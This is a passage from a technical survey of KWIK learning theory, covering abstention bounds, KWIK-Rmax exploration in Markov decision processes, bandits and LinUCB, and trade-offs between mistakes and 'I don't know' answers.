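Diuk and colleagues prove that, for k fixed hypotheses, any learner needs on the order of (k/ε²) ln(k/δ) abstentions in the worst case. In their proof, an adversary forces the learner to eliminate the k − 1 wrong hypotheses one at a time. Each elimination is as hard as determining which of two slot machines pays better, which is known to require on the order of (1/ε²) ln(1/δ) trials. An earlier method by Strehl, Diuk and Littman for a related problem had a bound proportional to k². The new algorithm removed a factor of k, and no further improvement of that kind is possible.

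The proof covers the term for comparing hypotheses but not the sum of the components' bounds. Diuk and colleagues call that sum unavoidable, but it can be much too high when the components learn from the same labels, as the distance and line learners did. If all k components had the same hypothesis class, for example, one would be enough. The constants can also be large. A coin learner needs 64 times as many flips to be accurate to within ε/8 as to within ε, even before allowing for the smaller failure probability.

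The lower bound means that a learner can't consider a very large number of classes without allowing for many "I don't know" answers. Suppose an outcome depends on three of 20 attributes, but the learner doesn't know which three. There are 1,140 possible sets, each with its own class, and the comparison term is proportional to that number. With five relevant attributes, there are 15,504 sets. Algorithms that learn from expert advice avoid this problem because they don't have to identify the rounds on which they might be wrong. They always make a prediction and aim to do nearly as well as the best expert in hindsight.

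A single component that abstains can also make the combined learner abstain. Under the cross-product rule, this discards useful information: if nine of ten probabilities are known, the learner reports none of them until the tenth is known too. For a union with noise-free labels, these abstentions are unavoidable if each component abstains only when the functions in its class that fit the data so far disagree on the input, because those functions are also in the combined version space.

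Adding a broad class as a safeguard in case the narrow ones are wrong can greatly increase the number of abstentions. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers up to a million, and the learner combines the class of straight lines with the class of all functions on those inputs. The second class guarantees that the target is covered. If the target is a line, the line learner knows it after two labels. But the component for the second class can only memorize, so it abstains on every new number. The combined learner abstains whenever a remaining component does, so it can abstain up to a million times. It never removes the memorizing component, because that component never makes a wrong prediction.

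## Using the known/unknown split to explore in reinforcement learning

When a KWIK learner says "I don't know", the agent lacks data about that part of the world, and it may be able to go there and collect some. Li and colleagues designed KWIK learning for this use. Their 2011 article gives a general algorithm, KWIK-Rmax, that turns any KWIK learner that learns how the world works into an agent that acts badly on only a limited number of steps.

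### Markov decision processes

Theorists usually model the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). On each step, the agent is in some state and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, here a number from 0 to 1, and moves to the next state. The expected reward and the probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and the chosen action.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected total of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step gives a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If no reward exceeds 1, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ).

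An agent that knows the rewards and transition probabilities can compute the best policy without trying any actions, but one that doesn't know them has to learn while it acts. In 2003, Sham Kakade proposed judging such an agent by its sample complexity of exploration, the number of time steps on which its policy's value from the current state is more than ε below that of the best policy. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a sample complexity equal to the number of states, or about one mistake per state. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its sample complexity stays below a polynomial in the size of the MDP, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). Like a KWIK bound, this limits how many bad steps occur but not when they occur.

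### An optimistic model with the gaps filled in

KWIK-Rmax uses one KWIK learner for the transition probabilities and another for the rewards. On every step, the agent does the following.

1. It asks both learners about every pair of a state and an action.
2. If both learners answer for a pair, it enters their predictions in a model of the world.
3. If either learner abstains, it enters a reward of 1 and a transition that always leads back to the same state.
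4. It computes the best policy for this model and takes the action that the policy prescribes.
5. It observes the reward and the next state, and passes them to whichever learner abstained on the pair it has just tried.

An unknown pair therefore has the maximum possible value in the model, 1/(1 − γ). The navigating agent was similarly optimistic when it provisionally set an unknown edge cost to zero.

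Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can earn 0.5 on every step by staying where it is, which is worth 5. The walk to an unknown pair earns nothing, and the model assigns that pair the highest possible value, 10. If the walk takes six steps, the trip is worth 0.9⁶ × 10, or about 5.3, so the agent goes. If it takes seven, the trip is worth about 4.8 and the agent stays. It may never learn what the distant pair does, but it doesn't need to, because even the highest possible reward there would leave the trip worth less than staying.

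In step 1, the agent asks about many pairs that it won't try, so it gets no label for them. Abstentions on these pairs don't count toward the KWIK bound, which limits only abstentions followed by an observation. The answers still have to be accurate, since the plan depends on all of them. The KWIK guarantee ensures this because it holds even against an adaptive adversary. If the learner would answer wrongly about any pair, an adversary that knew the truth could ask about that pair next and make the run fail, which can happen with probability at most δ.

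The gap in Walsh and colleagues' accuracy proof matters for the agents they built with their regression learner, because a guarantee that holds only for inputs fixed in advance wouldn't be enough.

### The bound on bad steps

Let B_T and B_R be the KWIK bounds of the transition learner and the reward learner. According to the theorem in the 2011 article, the number of steps on which KWIK-Rmax isn't within ε of optimal is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

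(B_T(ε_T, δ_T) + B_R(ε_R, δ_R)) / (ε(1 − γ)²),

leaving out logarithmic factors. The accuracy ε_T is a small constant times ε(1 − γ)², and ε_R is a small constant times ε(1 − γ). Each learner gets a fixed fraction of the failure probability δ.

The required accuracies depend on how errors add up over a plan. An error of ε_R in every reward adds up to at most ε_R/(1 − γ) over the discounted future. An error of ε_T in the transition probabilities can change the estimated value by up to ε_T/(1 − γ) on each step, because the next state may be worth anything up to 1/(1 − γ). Over the discounted future, these errors add up to at most ε_T/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, a tenth of the highest value, the transition probabilities must be accurate to within about 0.01.

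The rest of the formula comes from two cases. In the first, the agent's plan has a chance below about ε(1 − γ) of reaching an unknown pair soon. The plan's value in the model is then too high by at most about ε, since an unknown pair can add no more than 1/(1 − γ). The best policy's value in the model is never much lower than its true value, so the plan must also be nearly optimal in the real world.

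Otherwise, the agent has a chance of at least ε(1 − γ) of reaching an unknown pair within about 1/(1 − γ) steps, up to a logarithmic factor, and it gets a label when it does. It can get at most B_T + B_R labels, so this can't continue indefinitely. In the example, the agent has at least a one in ten chance of getting a label every 23 steps, so it collects at least one label every 230 steps or so on average.

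For a finite MDP with n states and m actions, each of the nm pairs has its own distribution over next states, which the agent can learn like a die with n faces. The transition learner needs about n²m/ε_T² abstentions, and substituting ε(1 − γ)² for ε_T gives

n²m / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶).

For ten states and four actions, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formula gives 400 million steps. It shows that the number of steps grows polynomially, but it is impractical for setting an agent's parameters.

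### Why few mistakes are not enough

A mistake bound, unlike a PAC guarantee, holds even when an agent's own choices determine its inputs, and it can be far smaller than a KWIK bound. But the 2011 article shows, with an MDP whose reward is a conjunction, that an agent can get stuck forever even if its learner makes few mistakes.

Suppose a machine has 20 switches, and an agent can flip one switch or none at each step. The machine gives a reward of 1 on each step where the switches meet a hidden rule, which may require any switch to be on or off, or ignore it. A guesser starts with a list of all 40 possible requirements. No setting can meet them all, so at first it predicts no reward for any setting. As with the earlier machine, each mistake shortens the list, and the guesser makes at most 21 mistakes.

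Suppose the rule fixes the position of every switch, so only one of the 1,048,576 settings gives a reward. The guesser predicts zero reward for every setting, whether or not the agent has visited it. A planner that uses these predictions rates all policies equally, so the agent has no reason to try anything new. The agent can stay in one unrewarded setting indefinitely, and the guesser's prediction will be right every time.

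A KWIK learner would answer "no payment" for the visited settings and abstain on the rest, so the agent would keep trying new ones. The learner might abstain about a million times, but this large bound reflects the real difficulty of exploring, since any agent needs about half a million trials on average to find one setting among a million if all are equally likely. A learner that predicted payment by default would also make the agent keep trying new settings, but it would make up to a million mistakes.

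### MDPs with structure

The theorem applies to any MDP whose transitions and rewards have KWIK learners, and a learner with a smaller bound on its "I don't know" answers gives a smaller bound on bad steps. The table lists the leading terms for the transition learner.

| Kind of MDP | What the learner estimates | Leading term of the KWIK bound |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, with n states and m actions | A distribution over next states for each of nm pairs | n²m/ε² |
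| Linear: each of k coordinates of the next state is a linear function of d inputs, plus noise | k weight vectors | kd³/ε⁴ |
| Typed: d-dimensional states of τ types, with noise variance at most b | An average movement and a spread for each of τm pairs | d²b²(τm)²/(ε²δ) |
| Factored: f yes/no factors, each depending on at most D known factors | fm2ᴰ coins | f³m2ᴰ/ε² |
| Factored, with the dependencies unknown | The coins and the dependencies | f^(D+3)m/ε² |

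The error ε is measured in each coordinate in the linear row, in each parameter in the typed row, and over the whole next-state distribution in the other rows.

A network of eight computers illustrates how a factored learner is built. Each machine is running or down, so there are 2⁸ = 256 states. The administrator can reboot any one machine or do nothing, which makes nine actions. The machines form a ring. A running machine fails on the next step with probability 0.05 if both its neighbours are running, and each neighbour that is down adds 0.3 to that probability.

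The learner for this MDP uses the composition rules on four levels.

1. A coin learner estimates the probability that one machine will run on the next step, for one action and one combination of on and off among three machines that may influence it.
2. The input-partition rule combines eight such coins, one per combination, into a table for those three machines.
3. The noisy union rule compares the tables for all 56 possible sets of three machines and discards those that predict worse.
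4. The cross-product rule repeats this for all eight machines, with a separate learner for each of the nine actions.

The probability of a complete next state is the product of the eight machines' probabilities. Errors in these factors add up, so each must be accurate to within ε/8. This requirement contributes f² to the f³ in the table. After every step, the agent sees which machines are running, so each component gets the observation it needs.

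A wrong set of three loses in step 3 because it mixes different situations. If a set omits a machine's right-hand neighbour, its table can't separate the steps with a 5% chance of failure from those with a 35% chance. If both kinds of step are equally common, its estimate settles near 20%, and its average squared error is larger than the correct set's on both.

Without the common factor 1/ε², the bound for the eight machines is about 590,000 if they are treated as an ordinary finite MDP, 37,000 if the learner knows the ring of dependencies, and 2.4 million if it has to learn them. Judging by these bounds, learning the dependencies isn't worth it at this size. With 20 machines and 21 actions, the finite-MDP bound is 23 trillion, compared with 1.3 million for known dependencies and 1.3 billion for unknown ones.

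Typed MDPs suit a vehicle that crosses different kinds of ground. In *Provably Efficient Learning with Typed Parametric Models*, Brunskill, Leffler and colleagues (2009) assume that the vehicle can see which type of ground it is on. Each action moves it by a fixed average amount plus random noise, and both depend on the type, so experience on one patch of gravel applies to all gravel. Their algorithm, CORL, treats a type-action pair as known after a set number of trials and plans optimistically about the rest, as Rmax does.

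CORL's sample complexity grows polynomially with the number of dimensions d, whereas dividing the space into a grid and running Rmax on the cells would make it grow exponentially. But the number of trials for each pair grows with d⁸ and with 1/(1 − γ)⁸, and the latter factor is 100 million when γ = 0.9. The number of trials also grows with 1/δ instead of log(1/δ), because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which is weaker than Hoeffding's.

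Sample complexity does not include the computation needed to plan. Brunskill and colleagues allow for an approximate planner, which most earlier proofs did not. The planners they consider that have guarantees work on a grid, so the computing time may still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

*Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) applies the same scheme to environments that change between episodes. Each episode comes with a vector of background information, such as a new patient's measurements, and the transition probabilities depend linearly on this vector. The agent can't learn each vector separately because it never sees the same one twice. Instead, it predicts the transition probabilities with a KWIK regression learner that has the bound of Walsh and colleagues, and it assigns the highest reward wherever the learner abstains.

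### Experiments with simulated and real agents

Diuk and colleagues built the Met-Rmax agent from the learner for factored MDPs with unknown dependencies. They compared it with SLF-Rmax, the earlier algorithm whose bound grows with the square of the number of candidate sets, and with Factored-Rmax, which is given the true dependencies at the start.

One test was a stock-trading simulation with three sectors of two stocks each, in ten runs of about 4,000 steps. Factored-Rmax reached a near-optimal policy soonest, as expected, since it was given the dependencies. Met-Rmax had to find them itself, but its total reward was within the margin of error of Factored-Rmax's. SLF-Rmax took clearly longer. The comparison is somewhat biased toward Met-Rmax, because Diuk and colleagues tuned its setting (seven samples per component) but took the settings of the other two from an earlier publication.

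They also ran the three agents on the eight-machine ring, this time tuning all three. The reward was 1 for each running machine, minus 1 for each reboot. The agents ranked in the same order over about 140,000 steps, but Met-Rmax was now visibly slower than Factored-Rmax. Met-Rmax did best with 50 samples, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size in the tens of thousands for ε = 0.1. The experiments therefore support the algorithm's design but don't test its guarantee.

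A third experiment used a LEGO robot with two driven wheels, on a flat surface under an overhead camera. The surface had two invisible kinds of terrain. On one, the four actions moved the robot left, right, forward and backward, and on the other, each action moved it the opposite way. The robot had four artificial sensors that divided the surface into regions in different ways, and only one sensor's division matched the terrain. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for leaving the surface and −0.025 for every other step.

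Diuk and colleagues compared four agents over ten episodes.

| Agent | What it used to divide the surface | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAM-Rmax | The correct sensor | Best; soon earned 0.75 per episode |
| SCRAM-Rmax | All four sensors, with the noisy union rule to choose among them | Second; reached the same policy |
| RAM-Rmax | The four sensors combined into many small regions | Third; total reward fell below −28 before it learned the best policy |
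| RAM-Rmax | An incorrect sensor | Worst; couldn't reach the goal |

An episode with a return of 0.75 takes about ten penalized steps before the goal. The agent with the combined sensors had the right information but had to learn each small region separately, which led to a long series of failures. The agent with the incorrect sensor had a hypothesis class that didn't contain the true model. It collected its ten samples for each region, treated the averages as known and planned with a false model, often until the time limit ended the episode. SCRAM-Rmax avoided this only because one of its four sensors was exactly right.

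Brunskill and colleagues tested CORL in four settings:

- PuddleWorld, a standard simulated navigation task.
- A task with a hard deadline, in which the agent has to learn how variable each type of ground is as well as how fast. When only arriving on time counts, a slow but predictable route can be better than a faster, erratic one.
- A simulated choice of routes for driving to work. The simulator drew its journeys from recorded trips by real cars.
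- A real robot car that learned to cross varied terrain.

In the reported experiments, the simple model of average movement plus noise captured the real dynamics well enough for the agent to learn a good strategy quickly. CORL's computing time was also competitive with existing methods, despite its exponential worst case. The noise in a real car's movement need not follow the bell curve that the proof assumes, so the theorem alone doesn't explain the good performance.

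### Exploring without a model

KWIK-Rmax learns a model of the world and plans with it. A model-free agent instead learns directly how valuable each action is in each state. In 2010, Lihong Li and Michael Littman reduced model-free learning to KWIK regression for tasks that last a fixed number of steps. Their algorithm, REKWIRE, uses a separate regression learner for each step.

In each state, the agent uses the current step's learner to predict the value of every action. If the learner abstains on an action, the agent tries that action. If it predicts a value for all of them, the agent takes the one with the highest value. On the last step, the training label is the reward. On earlier steps, the label is the reward plus the best value that the next step's learner predicts, so it is available only when that learner doesn't abstain. The learners therefore become reliable from the end of the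 task backwards, and errors in later learners' predictions carry over into the labels of earlier ones. With ten steps and an error of 0.1 at each, the first learner's values could be wrong by 1.

Li and Littman proved that the sample complexity of exploration is polynomial if the regression problem has an efficient KWIK learner. They also ran small demonstrations in which common exploration methods without guarantees failed. The reduction still depends on solving the regression problem efficiently, so it gives no useful guarantee for a class such as ReLU units, where KWIK bounds are exponential.

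### Bandits

A bandit problem is an MDP in which actions don't affect later states, so the agent only has to learn which action pays best. It can try any action on which its KWIK learner abstains. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, each such trial loses at most 1. On other rounds, an error of ε in two estimates can make the agent prefer an action that is worse by up to 2ε. The total loss relative to always choosing the best action, called regret, is then at most

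B(ε, δ) + 2εT over T rounds.

In 2013, Jacob Abernethy, Kareem Amin, Michael Kearns and Moez Draief extended this approach to problems with so many actions that the agent can't query the learner about each one. They assume a procedure that finds a nearly best action when it can query the payoff function. The agent runs this procedure on the KWIK learner's predictions. If the learner abstains on a query, the agent takes that action and gives the learner the payoff.

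They also proved that weaker requirements from supervised learning can't in general replace KWIK learnability. On the machine with a single paying setting, for example, a learner can make hardly any mistakes and still give the agent no help in finding that setting.

KWIK learnability is still not always necessary. Suppose an agent chooses a number from 1 to 1,000,000, where every number at or above an unknown threshold pays 1 and the rest pay 0. A KWIK learner may need a million abstentions because it must learn to predict the payoff of any number it is given. The agent needs only the best action, so it can always choose 1,000,000 and lose nothing.

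The most prominent practical descendant of KWIK regression is LinUCB, a news recommender that Lihong Li, Wei Chu, John Langford and Robert Schapire published in 2010 and tested on Yahoo's front page. The regression learner of Walsh and colleagues motivated it. LinUCB predicts the chance of a click from a vector x that describes a visitor and an article, and measures its uncertainty by √(x·Qx), where Q is the matrix from the regression learner. It adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction and shows the article with the highest total, rather than abstaining when the uncertainty is large.

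| Article | Predicted click rate | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| B | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| C | 1% | 2% | 3% |

If the multiple is 1, LinUCB shows article B, which may be better than A, and doesn't show C, which can't plausibly be as good as A. An agent that abstains whenever the uncertainty exceeds 1% would have to show both B and C until it knew their click rates.

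Li, Chu and colleagues tested the system on logs of over 33 million visits in which Yahoo had chosen the articles at random. They replayed the logs and counted a visit only if the system chose the article the visitor had seen. LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the visitors' characteristics, and its lead grew when data were scarcer. The figure includes the benefits of both personal recommendations and the uncertainty term, so it doesn't measure the value of the uncertainty term by itself.

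### Optimism without abstention

Most current theory of exploration follows LinUCB in using a bonus that shrinks gradually as data accumulates. A known/unknown split wastes data because the agent treats a state-action pair that is one sample short of the required number the same as one it has never tried.

Later algorithms for finite MDPs have much lower bounds than KWIK-Rmax. In 2010, István Szita and Csaba Szepesvári modified Rmax so that the bound grows in proportion to n instead of n². This works because a planner only needs the expected value of the next state to be accurate, not every next-state probability. In 2012, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proved that every algorithm needs at least on the order of nm/(ε²(1 − γ)³) steps in the worst case. They also proved an upper bound that matches this, up to logarithms, for MDPs where each action leads to only a few possible states. In the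 example with ten states and four actions, the formula gives 40,000 steps, compared with 400 million for KWIK-Rmax.

Many analyses now bound regret instead of counting bad steps. A KWIK agent has a weakness by this measure because it stops learning once its estimates are within ε and may then lose a little on every round. If the KWIK bound is C/ε², the best choice of ε gives a regret bound of about 3C^(1/3)T^(2/3) over T rounds, which is about 139,000 for C = 100 and a million rounds.

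The same count gives a better bound for an optimistic agent, whose loss on a round is at most about the uncertainty of the action it chooses. If at most C/ε² rounds have an uncertainty above ε, and this holds for every ε at once, then the j-th largest uncertainty is at most √(C/j). Summing over T rounds gives a total loss of at most about 2√(CT), or 20,000 in the example. The rounds with uncertainty above ε are those on which a KWIK learner would have abstained, but they are counted only in the proof, so the agent never has to choose an ε. Russo and Van Roy use the eluder dimension to bound this count for general classes of functions.

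Christoph Dann, Lattimore and Emma Brunskill formally defined the idea for MDPs in 2017. Their criterion, called uniform PAC, limits the number of bad episodes for every ε simultaneously, which implies both low regret and a limit on bad steps. Research on regret in finite MDPs has since concentrated on simpler algorithms and smaller lower-order terms. In 2025, for example, Harin Lee and Min-hwan Oh achieved the best possible growth rate for regret with a bonus proportional to one over the number of visits, without needing the agent's estimates to be fully optimistic.

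These results have largely replaced KWIK-Rmax as the source of the best exploration bounds. The KWIK theorem remains useful because it applies to any new kind of MDP once someone finds a KWIK learner for it.

Both approaches send the agent towards what it doesn't know, which is safe only if it can recover from what it finds there. The sample complexity of exploration compares the agent's policy with the best one from its current state. If a robot tries an unknown action, falls down the stairs and can never earn another reward, every policy has value zero from then on, so the robot's policy counts as optimal. Only steps before the fall can count as mistakes in the theorem's bound. An agent that might reach such states needs to use ⊥ differently, for example by asking a person before it acts.

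## Relaxing the demands: a few mistakes, or a truth outside the class

KWIK learning forbids inaccurate answers, which can force a learner to abstain a million times, as with the 20-switch machine. It also requires the learner's hypothesis class to contain the true model, and the LEGO robot with the incorrect sensor kept failing because its class didn't. Theorists have therefore studied learners that may make a few mistakes, learners whose hypotheses are only approximately right, and learners that are penalized for each abstention.

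### A budget of mistakes

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, let the learner make up to k mistakes and ask how few abstentions it needs. With k = 0, this is KWIK learning with noise-free yes/no answers. With k at least log₂|H|, a learner that follows the majority of the hypotheses still consistent with past answers needs no abstentions. Their algorithm covers the values of k in between.

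For each input, the learner counts the surviving hypotheses that answer yes and those that answer no. If the smaller group is no larger than a cutoff, the learner predicts the larger group's answer. This is worth the risk because a mistake would leave only the smaller group. If the smaller group is above the cutoff, the learner abstains, and the label it then receives eliminates many hypotheses, whether it is yes or no.

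Suppose H has 1,024 hypotheses and the learner may make one mistake. The cutoff is √1,024 = 32. Each abstention before the mistake eliminates at least 33 hypotheses, so there are at most 31 such abstentions. The mistake leaves at most 32 hypotheses, and the learner then switches to enumeration, which abstains at most 31 times. The total is at most 62 abstentions, compared with 1,023 for a learner that is allowed no mistakes.

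For larger k, the cutoff starts at |H|^(k/(k+1)), and the learner recomputes it after each mistake from the number of surviving hypotheses and the number of mistakes it has left. Sayedi and colleagues prove that it abstains at most

(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1))

times. For |H| = 1,024, this formula gives 1,024 abstentions for k = 0, 64 for k = 1 and 30 for k = 2. The first mistake therefore saves far more than the second.

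The learner in this model sees the true label after every round, even when it has made a prediction. A KWIK learner doesn't need this extra feedback, but a learner that can err may need it. Suppose exactly one point has the label yes, and the learner wrongly predicts no on it. If it never sees the label, an adversary can keep presenting that point, and the learner will make the same mistake each time. The bound on mistakes therefore doesn't apply to an agent that gets a label only when it asks for one.

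### Dropping eggs

Sayedi and colleagues link their algorithm to an old puzzle. A player has two identical eggs and must find the lowest floor of a ten-storey building from which an egg breaks, if there is one. The player can reuse an egg that survives a drop. The problem is to find how many drops the player needs in the worst case.

With a single egg, the player has to start at floor 1 and go up one floor at a time, which may take ten drops. With two eggs, four drops are enough. The player drops the first egg from floor 4, then 7, then 9, then 10, until it breaks. If it breaks at floor 4, the player tests floors 1, 2 and 3 with the second egg. If it breaks at floor 7, only floors 5 and 6 remain to be tested. The steps get shorter because each drop of the first egg leaves one fewer for the second.

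The puzzle's possible solutions are the eleven thresholds on the numbers 1 to 10, including one that no number reaches. A broken egg corresponds to a mistake, a drop that the egg survives corresponds to an abstention, and a learner allowed k mistakes has k + 1 eggs. The player chooses the floors, while an adversary chooses the learner's inputs, but the learner faces the same choice between a small loss now and a risk that leaves few possibilities open.

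Keeping the learner's cutoff fixed is simpler than shrinking it but gives a larger bound on the number of "I don't know" answers. For k = 1, a cutoff that stays at √|H| until the mistake gives a bound of 2√|H|, while one that shrinks with the version space gives about √(2|H|). For 1,024 hypotheses, these bounds are 64 and about 45.

### The exact trade-off for a given class

These bounds depend only on the size of the class, but two classes of the same size can require very different numbers of abstentions. A learner allowed one mistake never needs to abstain on single-point functions, but it still needs dozens of abstentions on thresholds if the class is large enough. Zhang and Chaudhuri define the extended Littlestone dimension, which captures the trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for each class.

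The definition represents an adversary's plan as a tree. Each branching point is an input with one branch for yes and one for no, and each path ends at a hypothesis that fits every label along it. The adversary starts at the top and goes down one level per round. If the learner predicts, the adversary reveals the opposite label, so the prediction is a mistake. If the learner abstains, the adversary reveals a label that the tree fixes in advance for that point. The extended Littlestone dimension for k mistakes is the largest combined number of mistakes and abstentions that an adversary, using some tree, can force on every learner that makes at most k mistakes.

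For example, with eleven thresholds and one permitted mistake, the adversary asks about 4, 7, 9 and 10 in turn, as in the egg-dropping puzzle.

| Input | If the learner abstains | If the learner predicts no | Costly rounds if it predicts here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Label no; 7 thresholds left | Label yes; 4 left, which force 3 abstentions | 4 |
| 7 | Label no; 4 left | Label yes; 3 left, which force 2 abstentions | 4 |
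| 9 | Label no; 2 left | Label yes; 2 left, which force 1 abstention | 4 |
| 10 | Label no; 1 left | Label yes; 1 left | 4 |

The learner loses four rounds whether it makes its mistake early, late or not at all. Predicting yes doesn't help, because the adversary then answers no and leaves at least as many thresholds. On the same class, the learner loses ten rounds if no mistakes are allowed and three if two or more are allowed.

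A recursive formula combines the ones for mistakes and abstentions. Write E(V, k) for the extended dimension of a version space V. It is zero when only one hypothesis is left. Otherwise, for k ≥ 1,

E(V, k) = 1 + the largest value, over x and its two labels a and b, of min{E(V_a, k − 1), E(V_b, k)}

where V_a contains the hypotheses that survive if the label of x is a. The first term covers a learner that predicts b and errs, and the second a learner that abstains and sees b. The learner takes the cheaper option, and the adversary picks the input and labels that make even that option expensive. When k = 0, the learner can only abstain, and the formula becomes the one for K(H). When k reaches the ordinary Littlestone dimension, the two dimensions are equal.

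The definition directly gives an optimal learner. When the surviving hypotheses disagree on an input, the learner computes how hard the remaining problem could be after a wrong yes, a wrong no or an abstention, and chooses the output for which this difficulty is smallest. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that no deterministic learner has a smaller worst case for any class, finite or infinite. Running this learner on a large class may be impractical, since the recursion may pass through exponentially many subsets of the class.

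They also derive a sharper bound for finite classes. The total number of mistakes and abstentions is at most the largest t for which

1 + t + C(t, 2) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|,

where C(t, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from t. Thresholds reach this limit exactly. For 1,024 hypotheses, the two bounds are as follows.

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions, by the formula of Sayedi and colleagues | Mistakes and abstentions together, by the sharper bound |
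|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 11 |
| 5 | 19 | 10 |

A learner that follows the majority makes up to ten mistakes on such a class. According to the last row, another learner can make at most five mistakes while keeping the total of mistakes and abstentions to at most ten, so it exchanges mistakes for abstentions one for one. Lowering the mistake limit further requires more abstentions per mistake, and eliminating the last mistake requires nearly a thousand.

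Some classes allow no gradual trade-off between mistakes and abstentions. For functions that mark up to l exceptional points in an infinite set, a learner allowed l mistakes never needs to abstain, but Zhang and Chaudhuri show that with l − 1 mistakes no finite number of abstentions is enough.

### Algorithms that run quickly

The general method of Sayedi and colleagues also has to count the surviving hypotheses, which is impractical when there are 2ⁿ of them. They therefore give faster algorithms for two important classes. One is monotone disjunctions, which mirror the rules for the machine with switches. Suppose a patient is allergic to some of n ingredients and reacts to any meal containing at least one of those. The learner sees each meal's ingredients and must predict whether the patient will react.

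The learner sorts the ingredients into allergens, safe ingredients and unknown ones, and all of them start as unknown. If a meal contains a known allergen, it predicts a reaction. If every ingredient is safe, it predicts none. The remaining meals contain at least one unknown ingredient and no known allergen:

- If there are two or more unknown ingredients, the learner predicts a reaction. If it is wrong, all of them are safe.
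- If there is exactly one, the learner abstains, and the outcome shows whether that ingredient is an allergen.

Each mistake settles at least two ingredients and each abstention settles one. With n ingredients, the learner therefore makes at most n/2 mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it abstains at most n − 2M times. For 20 ingredients, the worst case ranges from 20 abstentions with no mistakes to ten mistakes with no abstentions. Every mistake is a false alarm, so the learner never calls an unsafe meal safe. A learner that may never err can need 1,048,575 abstentions on the same problem.

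The algorithm has a lower worst-case penalty than pure guessing whenever an abstention is penalized less than a mistake. If a mistake has penalty 1 and an abstention has penalty c, the algorithm's worst-case total is n/2 or cn, whichever is larger, while a guesser's is n. With n = 20 ingredients and c = 0.25, the totals are 10 and 20.

A second version makes at most n/3 mistakes by also recording pairs of ingredients. If a meal with two unknown ingredients causes a reaction, at least one of the two must be an allergen. Any later meal that contains both will also cause a reaction, and if one turns out to be safe, the other must be an allergen. Each mistake now determines whether at least three ingredients are allergens. If the learner makes M mistakes, it abstains at most 3n/2 − 3M times.

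Erik Demaine and Morteza Zadimoghaddam extended this idea in 2013. *The “Knows What It Knows” Learning Model and Extensions* (Flemotomos, 2018) describes their algorithm, which makes at most n/k mistakes for any constant k, while the number of abstentions still grows only in proportion to n. The algorithm stores groups of up to k ingredients, each group known to contain an allergen, and predicts a reaction if a meal contains one of these groups. It also predicts a reaction, at the risk of a mistake, if the meal has more than k unknown ingredients or if some of its ingredients appear together in many stored groups. If there is no reaction in the latter case, those ingredients are safe, so the learner can remove them from all those groups, leaving many smaller, more informative ones. The limitation is that the constant multiplying n in the abstention bound grows at least exponentially with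 k.

The other class is linear separators, or halfspaces. An adversary can force any number of mistakes and abstentions on an unrestricted halfspace, so Sayedi and colleagues assume that there is a margin. Every input is a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, and none lies closer than γ to the boundary. There are infinitely many halfspaces, so the learner measures the volume of the set of weight vectors that fit the labels so far instead of counting hypotheses. The margin guarantees that this volume never falls below a certain minimum, since small changes to the true weights don't alter any label. The ratio of the starting volume to the minimum is

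R = (1 + √d/γ)ᵈ.

With a budget of k mistakes, the learner predicts when at most a share 1/R^(1/k) of the volume supports the opposite answer. Each mistake then divides the volume by at least R^(1/k), which can happen only k times before the volume reaches the minimum. On all other inputs, the learner abstains. Each abstention removes at least about a share 1/R^(1/k) of the volume, so the number of abstentions is of the order of R^(1/k) log R.

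In ten dimensions with a margin of 0.1, a learner that never abstains and always predicts the label with the larger volume makes about 50 mistakes. Without constant factors, the formula gives about 140 abstentions if 25 mistakes are allowed, 1,100 for ten and 37,000 for five. Computing the volumes exactly is intractable, but the learner can estimate the shares by sampling random weight vectors from the set. The number of samples also grows with R^(1/k), so allowing fewer mistakes increases both computation and abstentions.

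### Rules with exceptions

Zhang and Chaudhuri also consider a truth that may lie outside H but matches some hypothesis in H except on at most l inputs. The learner knows l, but not which inputs are the exceptions. The exceptions are part of the truth, not errors in the recorded labels, so the learner makes a mistake if it gives the hypothesis's answer on one of them.

Even a single hypothesis can then force the learner to abstain without limit. Suppose the hypothesis is that every email is legitimate, at most two emails are exceptions, and the learner may make one mistake. If the learner never answers on a new email, it abstains forever. If it does answer, the adversary makes that email the first exception. The learner then has no mistakes left and may still face a second exception, so it has to abstain on every new email. In general, no finite number of abstentions is enough if the number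 of allowed mistakes, k, is less than the number of possible exceptions, l. For some infinite classes with Littlestone dimension d, the learner must be allowed at least l + d mistakes. Choosing randomly between predicting and abstaining doesn't remove either limit.

With a finite class and a budget of at least l, the problem becomes manageable again. The total number of mistakes and abstentions is at most

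e(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k + 1 − l)),

where e is about 2.718. The l exceptions use up part of the budget, and only the rest reduces the number of abstentions. With 1,024 hypotheses and two exceptions, the bound is about 8,350 for two mistakes, 348 for three and 137 for four.

For an infinite class with Littlestone dimension d, the corresponding bound is (k + 1)e^((2k + 2)/(k + 1 − l − d)) for k ≥ l + d. With d = 3 and l = 2, it falls from about 977,000 at k = 5 to 370 at k = 11, so the guarantee is almost useless when the mistake budget is close to the minimum.

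### A truth close to the class

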